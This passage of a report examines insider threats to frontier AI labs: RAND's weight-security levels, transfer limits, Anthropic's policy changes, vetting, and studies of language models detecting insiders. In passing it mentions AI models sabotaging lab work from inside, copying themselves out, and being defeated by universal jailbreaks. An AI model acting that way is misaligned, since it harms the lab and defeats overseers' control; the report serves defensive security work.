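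When the possible target is the chief executive, officials also have to choose whom to warn. If they brief only him, they rely on the judgement that the suspected operation is meant to affect. The board can act if they brief the chair as well, but this exposes his private life to colleagues based only on a suspicion. Companies could make the choice easier by naming in advance an independent director with a security clearance to receive such warnings.

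More warnings would also require staff. ITIF, the Washington think tank where Castro works, argued in 2025 that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft. It wanted the government to focus on preventing theft rather than investigating it afterwards. Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to find out whether other important companies are at risk without knowing it.

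### Private life and stricter duties for executives

An employer can legitimately ask staff about conflicts of interest, for example, "Do you have a close personal or financial relationship with anyone at a customer, supplier or competitor?" Staff can answer yes without saying whether the person is a lover, a cousin or an old friend, because the remedy is the same. The company has much less reason to ask who its staff are sleeping with, read their private messages or have them followed, and employment and privacy law may forbid it.

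Everyone in a given post should also get the same question. A rule that covered only relationships with Chinese people would mainly affect staff with family in China, and would miss a conflict with an American customer. The US government asks people with security clearances to report close contacts with foreigners, but they agreed to this in exchange for access to state secrets.

There is a good case for stricter duties on executives than on engineers. Executives can commit the whole company, fewer people can check their decisions, and company law already requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. There are also few of them, so a company can examine their conflicts of interest carefully without watching thousands of people. But an engineer who can copy model weights may be able to do more damage in an afternoon than most vice-presidents could in a year. It makes more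 sense to tie the duty to what a person can do than to a job title. Engineers with the most sensitive access would declare outside work and ties to competitors, and anyone who can approve a sale would declare ties to customers.

Strict duties have little effect if enforcing them would cost the company too much. Castro estimates that Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value during the crisis, and Huang was back within 11 days. Gonawela (2026), in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert*, argues that planning for an executive's sudden departure is now a matter of national security. A board with a credible successor can suspend a chief executive during an investigation, and a security officer who knows this has more reason to speak up.

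## How frontier labs assess and limit insider risk

An engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights may be able to do more damage than most executives, so a lab needs a way to judge how well it protects the weights from its own staff. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the five security levels usually used for this, SL1 to SL5. It defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

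| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Least privilege, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers rather than laptops, with a record of every access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that prevent copying, caps on who has access, two-person control, background checks, reporting by colleagues |
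| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Transfer limits built into hardware, a waiting period for code changes, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except for public use, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. SL2 is not meant to stop them, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

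RAND based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and two who specialised in insider threats. It calls its lists of measures benchmarks, not a standard, so a company's claim to be "at SL3" is its own opinion unless an outside party has tested the claim. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any company.

### What RAND recommends for systems and for people

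Most of the SL3 measures against insiders are technical controls meant to let researchers use the weights without being able to read them. RAND suggests three ways to do this. Researchers can work through an interface, checked by security staff, that returns only the model's outputs. They can run any code on a server that releases data very slowly. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

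An interface can have flaws that are easy to overlook. For example, an engineer can extract all the weights by repeatedly running a function that reads one at a time. RAND therefore also wants to limit how many people have the more flexible kinds of access: at most 100 for the slow server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

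An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can get around two-person control by proposing a change from one and approving it from the other. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before the change takes effect, so that other staff have time to see it and object.

RAND recommends that a lab at SL3 run background checks on all employees and screen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. The lab should also train staff to recognise an approach from a spy and report suspicious behaviour, and tell them that it monitors their use of the weights. In support of reporting, RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The finding is a fair reason to make reporting easy, but it covers only convicted employees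 and doesn't measure how often colleagues noticed similar behaviour in people who had done nothing wrong.

RAND also explains why a recruited insider may show no sign of grievance or greed. A recruiter can pretend to be anyone, and may tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or tell one who thinks the company is too secretive that a leak would serve the public. Such an employee could be happy at work, free of debt and convinced they are doing right. A manager looking for resentment would miss them, but a limit on copying would still apply to them.

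Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about transfer limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### Why weights are easier to protect than ideas

A limit on transfer speed can give a security team time to notice that a model's weights are being moved. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is about a terabyte, or a million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, moving it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

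A thief might not need the whole terabyte. RAND advises labs to assume that someone could store each weight in half a byte and still have a model that works well. To allow for further savings, it advises them to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The table compares these sizes with a page of notes on a training method, about 3,000 characters long. The last column uses RAND's example of a strict limit, 400 kilobytes an hour.

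| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 285 years |
| Compressed weights | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days | 143 years |
| RAND's cautious assumption | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 28 hours | 29 years |
| A page of notes | 3 kilobytes | Instant | Instant | 27 seconds |

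An insider with an ordinary fast connection could copy out the weights before anyone reads the alert, whereas under the strict limit the copying would take longer than a career. However, the limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each receive one gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 acting together would need 20 months.

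Any limit that still lets people work will also let a page of notes out, and an engineer can describe the main idea to a friend in about a minute without using a computer. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working on SL5, said in a talk that some of the most valuable secrets are only a couple of lines of code (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). RAND left these secrets out of its scale partly because they are so easy to take. A model's architecture, the structure that engineers choose before training begins, can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights.

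Two-person control has the same limitation. A computer can block a file from being copied until a second person approves, but nothing can make an engineer wait for approval before speaking. Transfer limits and two-person control therefore protect weights far better than ideas, and the main technical control for ideas is to share them with fewer people.

### Estimates of where the labs stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were still much lower. This was her personal judgement from dealing with the companies, and she noted that none of it was public.

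In a more recent estimate, the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the labs' security at roughly SL3, which should stop most criminals and insiders but not a determined state. According to the commentary, Anthropic has some SL4 measures, including limits on outgoing data. However, Anthropic applies these limits in its network, while SL4 calls for them in hardware, where someone who controls the software can't switch them off.

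Neither estimate rests on an audit, and recent events suggest that SL3 may overstate protection against insiders. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. The contractor was an insider because it had authorised access, even if the people who used the model were not insiders. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to hold suppliers with access to sensitive material to the lab's own security standard.

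### How Anthropic changed its position on insiders

Anthropic publishes more about its security than most labs, so its position is the easiest to trace. Its main document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked the protections a model's capabilities required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

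In October 2024 Anthropic described the protections it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The plan is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) and resembles RAND's SL3. Staff would get temporary access to the weights, and only after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting another employee's approval. Anthropic would sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to expose intruders. It also promised a structured insider threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks.

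Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. That month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access to them. The standard therefore no longer promised protection from the employees best placed to take the weights. ASL-3 promises less protection from insiders than SL3, despite the shared number.

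Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so protecting against them would barely change the risk. For the other capability that called for ASL-3, automating AI research, the company was mainly worried about models sabotaging its work from inside.

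The argument is reasonable about probabilities but weaker about consequences. One employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving large numbers of people the model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak within days, but it can't recall a published file. The timing also invited suspicion, because the company made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the new standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

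Critics have also asked who counts as an insider. Amazon and Google process Anthropic's models in their data centres, and some of their staff may be able to reach the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that readers of the policy took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, the exclusion doesn't cover cloud companies' staff, so the standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights from them. It matters little for security who employs a person with access, but whether Anthropic has kept its promise depends on how "insiders" is defined.

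### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strongest statement about insiders is an industry-wide recommendation that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to use models to cause a catastrophe once those models can do the work of a lab's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expects this to require strict internal limits, monitoring or both, that would apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

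This goes further than ASL-3 in one way, by covering an employee who misuses a model inside the company as well as one who steals it. It would also cover a case like Nvidia's, where a spy's possible target ran the company. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's own commitments are more modest and have target dates. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) sets a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It also wants to complete most of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027.

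Anthropic also tightened access to its own risk assessments. Until July 2026 it promised to show the full versions to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The company said it made the change because some of the material is highly sensitive and its workforce is growing. The change applies the principle of least privilege to the assessments, but it also means that fewer employees can check whether the company is describing its risks honestly.

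Most of the completed changes that Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are technical. From April 2026 the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, because its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and its old controls had not kept up with its use of AI agents. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that has not been specifically allowed, and made unexpected activity on its machines easier to see.

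None of this requires knowing about an employee's character or circumstances. Labs did this work more in response to outside hackers and misbehaving models than to staff, but having fewer accounts and blocking traffic also hinder a dishonest employee.

The monitoring still has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, points out that retrospective checks did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic said at the end of August it had extended these checks to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

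### False applicants and pressure on staff

Anthropic described the human side of the threat most directly in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover business risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In those pages, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and people backed by foreign states could pressure employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

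Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning about pressure on staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone has pressured them. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened. It fits the pattern of North Korean workers taking remote jobs under stolen identities, though Anthropic did not say who the applicants were, how many there were or whether it had hired any.

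False applicants are the clearest case for vetting. Someone hired under a stolen identity receives an account and a badge like any other recruit, and has the same access as a genuine employee under the company's access limits. Checking identity before hiring keeps them out. But confirming an applicant's identity is much easier than predicting whether a genuine recruit will one day turn against the company.

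### Intelligence hires and closed offices

The Financial Times reported on 24 November 2026 that large technology companies were hiring from US intelligence agencies to guard against foreign spies. In Constantin's summary, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, not on published policy. Anthropic confirmed part of the account, telling the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

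Some of these measures predate the recorder at OpenAI. In August 2025 the company put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security worldwide. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA.

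Former intelligence officers know how spies choose and approach their targets, while few software engineers do. They may also bring habits that are poorly suited to a lab. Intelligence agencies work with people who have agreed to intrusive checks, and each person usually knows only a small part of the agency's work. Thiergart argued that such strict separation would reduce AI companies' productivity too much and that US security clearances take too long. She also said that labs depend heavily on staff who are not US citizens, and urged the industry to find new ways of vetting anyone who wants to help.

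The Financial Times also described how OpenAI and Meta restrict access to their offices. OpenAI has closed off some areas with turnstiles and what it calls "tented spaces", and has separate public and private meeting rooms with different entry rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These are among the few technical controls that help protect ideas, because they keep people without access from overhearing conversations or reading whiteboards.

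### Published policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other labs' published frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover staff in less detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that reaches its highest risk category, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this a welcome exception among such policies but finds the details vague or missing. OpenAI was more specific in a 2024 account of its research systems, which said that access to model weights needed more than one approval, a form of two-person control.

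The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a lab that followed the first recommendation could still be exposed to a dishonest employee. Under Meta's 2025 framework, only a core research team can access a model that Meta considers high-risk.

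Policies of this kind can't show how well the controls work. Anthropic goes furthest in allowing outsiders to check. It commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed its own procedures, and in some circumstances has outside experts assess the reasoning in its risk reports. Neither review tests whether an employee could steal the model weights. At SL3, RAND recommends testing this by giving an outside team an employee's login and asking the team to try to steal the weights.

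The most detailed outside evidence about any lab's insider controls comes from the courts. Google's investigators testified at Linwei Ding's trial about failures that would have been hard to guess from the company's policies before 2023. A lab that has had no trial may have better controls than Google, or it may not have caught anyone.

### What the law requires

Regulators have started to turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into obligations. The most specific provisions on insiders are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

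Companies covered by the code's safety and security chapter must name insiders among the threats that their security is meant to stop. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control this access. They must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. On the technical side, they must isolate models to stop them copying themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering.

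The code's checks depend on access, whereas RAND would check every employee. The narrower approach is sensible for protecting weights, but it leaves a gap in protecting ideas, because a researcher who never touches the weights may still know the training method.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is less detailed. The largest developers must publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. They can choose the means, so a lab could comply with technical controls alone.

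### Removing access instead of predicting betrayal

The best argument for technical controls is that they don't require anyone to predict who will betray the company. If only 20 people can copy the weights, no one else can, whether they are resentful, in debt, being blackmailed or sincerely convinced that a leak would help the world. The limit also stops an outsider who has stolen the password of an employee outside that group, and it applies equally to all staff in the same role.

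The cases at Google and OpenAI support this. Little in Ding's personnel record would have marked him as a risk, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI, looked like a strong recruit. Researchers who discussed the OpenAI case concluded that AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

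The argument has limits even for weights. Somebody must be able to copy them, if only to set up a new data centre, and somebody has to run the system that enforces the rules. RAND's cap of 20 would reduce the number of people who must be trusted, but it wouldn't make those 20 trustworthy. There is still a good case for vetting this very small group carefully, which is cheaper and less intrusive than vetting a whole company.

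The main drawback of these controls is that they slow work down. RAND acknowledges that popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying their inner workings, needs full access to the weights and so meets none of RAND's three options for SL3. Safety researchers are among those who use such tools. Security reviews before sensitive actions also add delays, and a researcher who waits a day for approval may lose track of an experiment.

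Anthropic's 2026 effort gives some idea of how much such measures disrupt other work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training models and paused most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer, but permanent isolation would be harder. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow people down, and planned to run some models in such environments soon.

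These burdens fall on people who can complain, resign or look for ways round the rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what they could accept before tightening controls, because a design that ignores the people who must work under it is likely to fail. This is more practical advice about technical controls than a separate defence. A researcher who finds the approved route unbearable may make an unofficial copy of the data, creating a risk that the company's logs don't cover.

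### Growth in both kinds of defence

The record shows growth in both kinds of defence and no shift from one to the other. Human-focused defences have expanded in some places. Anthropic has staff to watch for internal risk, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and the EU's code requires signatories to carry out background checks. But RAND's recommendations and Anthropic's plans already included vetting and reporting by colleagues in 2024, so the labs are mostly extending an existing idea.

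Technical controls have grown at least as much as human-focused ones, and the evidence for them is better. Anthropic has published a list of the changes it made and the work it gave up to make them, whereas the evidence for the intelligence hires comes largely from the Financial Times's sources. The newspaper's account also covers turnstiles and closed buildings. Hiring a few former intelligence officers attracts attention, but it probably costs a company much less than reassigning 150 engineers for several months.

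The growing power of AI models may be pushing labs further towards technical controls. Limiting access and blocking network traffic work on both people and models, while background checks and staff support work only on people. A lab worried about both therefore gets more for its money from technical controls.

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is the hardest to classify because the company wants to detect worrying behaviour by people but plans to do so from records of development work, such as who changed which code. This is a broader version of the monitoring that Google and TSMC already had. It would become a human-focused defence if Anthropic added data on pay, performance reviews or travel, none of which are in the published goal.

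## Joining personnel data to device data

Anthropic's planned records of its development work would show who copied a file, but not whether that person had resigned the day before. If a company joins personnel data to device data, the same analyst can see both facts. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends this partly because of premises 3 and 4, that human signals appear before technical ones and that adding them improves defence. Real insiders may well show such signals early, but the signals help little if many harmless employees show them too.

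### From records to access in six steps

A system that adapts to the person works roughly as follows.

1. The company collects device logs, badge scans and personnel records, such as roles, leave, resignations and declared outside work, and matches them to the same person. Poor matching is costly. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection software on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Without the inventory that links people to their devices, false alarms rose by 64%.
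2. Behavioural analytics software sets a normal pattern for each person, based on their own past and on colleagues in similar jobs. A chip designer might usually open 40 files a day from two projects, all in working hours.
3. The software scores departures from the pattern. A rare event usually counts for more than a common one, and several small departures can add up to an alert.
4. An analyst reviews the alert and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a deadline or a change of team.
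5. If the analyst finds none, the company narrows the person's access, for example by requiring a colleague's approval for large copies. It restores the access once it has an explanation.
6. The company records the outcome and adjusts the software, so that harmless patterns stop raising alerts.

Learning from outcomes is hard because so few employees steal anything. The software learns almost entirely from cases that analysts closed as harmless, and analysts can be wrong. A system that learned from Google's decision to close its first inquiry into Linwei Ding would have treated his 66 uploads as a false alarm and might have given his next ones a lower risk score.

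### Continuous vetting of people with security clearances

The US government already runs the personnel half of such a system on a very large scale. It used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, but now checks them continuously. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this work, ended periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*.

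Most of the data comes from outside the workplace. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* described the system in 2021 as software that scans government and commercial records for signs of crime or other problems. In February 2026 DCSA extended Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds, to more contractors' staff. Agencies add their own information, and investigators follow up some of the alerts, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. An arrest is a warning sign whatever the employee's usual behaviour, so these checks mostly don't establish what is normal for each person first.

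Continuous vetting gives some support to premise 3. The agency can learn of an arrest or a serious debt soon after it happens, whereas under the old system it might not have found out for years if the employee didn't report it. In the last quarter of 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), a post on a job board for cleared staff. An alert is new if no one, including the employee, had already reported the matter.

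At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about 57 new alerts a quarter. Hardly any would concern espionage, because a drink-driving arrest can matter for a clearance without suggesting any wish to steal. The council's metrics show that the system finds information early. They count the alerts and how many were new, but not how many led investigators to someone who was causing harm, so they don't show whether the system stops insiders.

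DCSA has also struggled to deal with what the system finds. Unresolved alert cases rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In September LaToya Coleman, who heads enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts, ExecutiveGov reported. About 948,000 of the people enrolled work in industry, roughly a quarter, so the total is near 3.8 million. Slow reviews at that scale can do harm, because an employee with an innocent explanation may lose an opportunity while waiting to give it.

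GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some statistics used to oversee the clearance process in 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete, partly because DCSA made a calculation error. The Performance Accountability Council doesn't expect the full version of continuous vetting until fiscal year 2028, because it depends on a computer system that is still in development. Agencies are preparing to add staff in low-risk positions to continuous vetting during fiscal year 2027, according to the council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. That will probably add many alerts about people who have little access to anything sensitive.

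AI labs and chip makers can't simply copy this system, because their staff haven't agreed to such checks, and privacy and employment laws limit what a private employer can collect.

### The critical path to a hostile act

Records of debts and arrests are more useful to an analyst who knows how such problems lead to insider harm. Shaw and Sellers (2015) describe a path to such harm with four elements in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article in the CIA's journal.

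| Element | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personal predispositions | Heavy drinking, a psychiatric disorder that affects judgement, a history of breaking rules, ties to adversaries |
| Stressors | A death in the family, a poor performance review, debt |
| Concerning behaviour | Arguments with colleagues, security violations, unreported travel |
| Poor organisational response | Ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly, dismissing the person abruptly |

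Risk grows as these elements accumulate, usually in roughly this order. Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had a difficult childhood and problems in the army, and reacted violently to counselling about her performance. The army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified systems.

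The evidence comes mainly from studies of people who were caught. In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In an unpublished analysis from 2010, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over information. Research on attacks against computer systems found that 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or security violations.

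These figures support the first half of premise 3, that human signals often appear before the harm. But like the US Department of Defense figure that RAND cites, they have no comparison group of ordinary employees. The bad experiences at work included poor reviews, stressful surroundings and trouble with colleagues. If 60% of harmless employees have also had one, these experiences are only about 1.5 times as common among insiders. Studies of convicted people also miss insiders who were never caught, and those insiders may have shown fewer signs.

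The model probably fits angry saboteurs better than people who steal to advance their careers. Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems. The model doesn't fit Ding or Chen Li-ming, who photographed TSMC's files, because neither seems to have acted out of anger.

A company can change its own response more easily than the other elements. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who was fired for monitoring executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him when they removed him. He had an obvious interest in blaming the company, but dismissing someone politely takes little effort.

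Shaw and Sellers suggest that analysts could give each factor points and compare a person's total with known cases. But they write that the ability to predict who will cause harm is "not well established", and they recommend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to a security team's attention. This restriction is sensible because insiders are likely to be more common in that group than in the whole workforce.

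### Why personality and background are poor screens

*An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, links insider risk to low agreeableness, low extraversion and especially narcissism. Even with such a link, testing for these traits before hiring may be almost useless for finding insiders.

Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees intend harm, and 30% of people who intend harm score high on narcissism, compared with 10% of other staff. Flagging high scorers would pick out about 500 harmless employees and one or two of the five. Only about one in 300 of those flagged would intend harm, even though the trait is three times as common among people who do. Age, sex and nationality would do no better, because thousands of harmless employees share them.

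PERSEREC, a US defence research centre, found that psychological screening takes considerable expertise, time and money, and that applicants are likely to misrepresent themselves. It recommended limiting any expansion of screening to the highest-risk groups and checking for dishonest answers.

Another disadvantage of traits is that they hardly change. A high narcissism score is the same in the month before a theft as in the five years before that, so analysts can't use it to decide when to look, as they can with the date of a resignation or a sudden rise in copying.

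### Why most alerts point to innocent people

The base rate, the share of staff who intend harm, limits even a very good test. Suppose five of the 5,000 people at the same company intend harm, a base rate of 0.1%, and software flags unusual copying by 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The software flags 90% of the 5 employees who intend harm, or 4.5 on average. It also flags 1% of the 4,995 harmless employees, or about 50. So about 8% of the flags are right (4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50)). For half the flags to be right, the software could flag only about one harmless employee in 1,100.

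Repeating the test flags more harmless employees. If the company runs it every month and the mistakes fall on people at random, about 570 of them will have been flagged at least once by the end of a year.

More evidence can make a flag more reliable. Suppose half of those who intend harm have resigned, against one in ten of the rest. If resignations and unusual copying are otherwise unrelated, a resignation multiplies the odds that a flagged employee intends harm by five. The odds rise from 0.09 (4.5 to 50) to 0.45, which makes the flag about 31% likely to be right. A fact that is more common among harmless people lowers the odds. MITRE (2024) warns that scoring only the negative signs, without such protective factors, can produce many false positives.

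In practice, people who are leaving often copy personal files or prepare notes for their successor, so the 50 harmless employees with unusual copying will include more leavers than usual. If 40% of the 50 have resigned, instead of 10%, a resignation adds very little evidence that the copying is harmful.

| What the company acts on | People who intend harm | Harmless people | Share of flags that are right |
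|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual copying | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Unusual copying and a resignation, if unrelated | 2.25 | 5 | 31% |
| Unusual copying and a resignation, if related | 2.25 | 20 | 10% |

Requiring both signals also means the company misses the half of the guilty who haven't resigned, and Ding did most of his copying long before he resigned. It would be better to use resignations to put leavers at the top of the analyst's list without ignoring everyone else.

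This arithmetic is the best argument for premise 4 because it shows when personnel data help. A signal helps only if it is more common among the guilty than the innocent and adds something the device data did not already reflect. One hard deadline can cause late-night logins, weekend logins and long hours, so these may not be three separate warnings.

### What detection studies have found

Companies rarely release their activity logs, so researchers usually work with simulated ones. The standard collection is CERT, a set of simulated office records from Carnegie Mellon University. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one version with 1,000 employees, 70 of them insiders, and a larger one with 2,000 employees, 99 of them insiders.

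Much recent research uses language models to read these logs. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026), one model turned every ten consecutive actions into 17 risk scores, such as how unusual the file access was. A second model read the scores in order and decided which groups of actions were malicious. The best combination of models found 94% of the malicious groups, and 49% of the groups it flagged were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 64%.

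The test data weaken that result. About 46% of the groups were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 63%. Based on the published figures, the system wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless groups. All the groups came from the logs of the 99 insiders, so the test included no ordinary employees. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower in normal use.

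*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on a more varied set of simulated records, which covered 51 days and included chat messages, code and logins. Only 3.6% of the records were signs of a threat. The models' final verdicts had high F1 scores, between 0.80 and 1.0, but the simulated company had only three insiders, so a model could score 0.80 by finding two of them and accusing nobody else.

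In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then logged in to the employee's account. Flynt found that the weaker models detected the attack but identified the employee as the culprit. Flynt also found that a rule requiring two kinds of evidence before an alert is escalated will always miss a careless insider who leaves only one, such as a password pasted into shared code.

Canale measured how many false alarms a security team would have to read. On CERT data, software that flagged any unusual behaviour found 89% of the attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining the signals about each person and giving less weight to common ones reduced the false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but the software then found only about 47% of the attacks.

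Language models can also help sort the alerts, but they make serious mistakes. In Canale's simulated company, they closed about 90% of the false alarms, but 31% to 44% of the attacks the software had detected disappeared from the analysts' list. A better design sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and let the model Gemini 4 close only some of the others. That system found 61% of the attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, but it found only 17% of attacks of kinds its rules had not been tuned to catch.

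### How far CERT results carry over to real companies

High scores on CERT are weak evidence that software would work at a lab or a chip maker. The clearest problem is that CERT has too many insiders. In the version with 1,000 employees, 7% are insiders, compared with 0.1% in the example above. If a test caught 90% of insiders and wrongly flagged 1% of other staff, 87% of the people it flagged in that version of CERT would be insiders, compared with only 8% in the example.

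CERT's records are also much simpler than real ones. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated samples of log entries for realism from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while records of real people in a student competition averaged 4.25. The timing of activity in CERT looks fairly normal, but the content often makes no sense; one sample email is about a ballet. Results based on login times may therefore carry over to real records better than those based on what people write.

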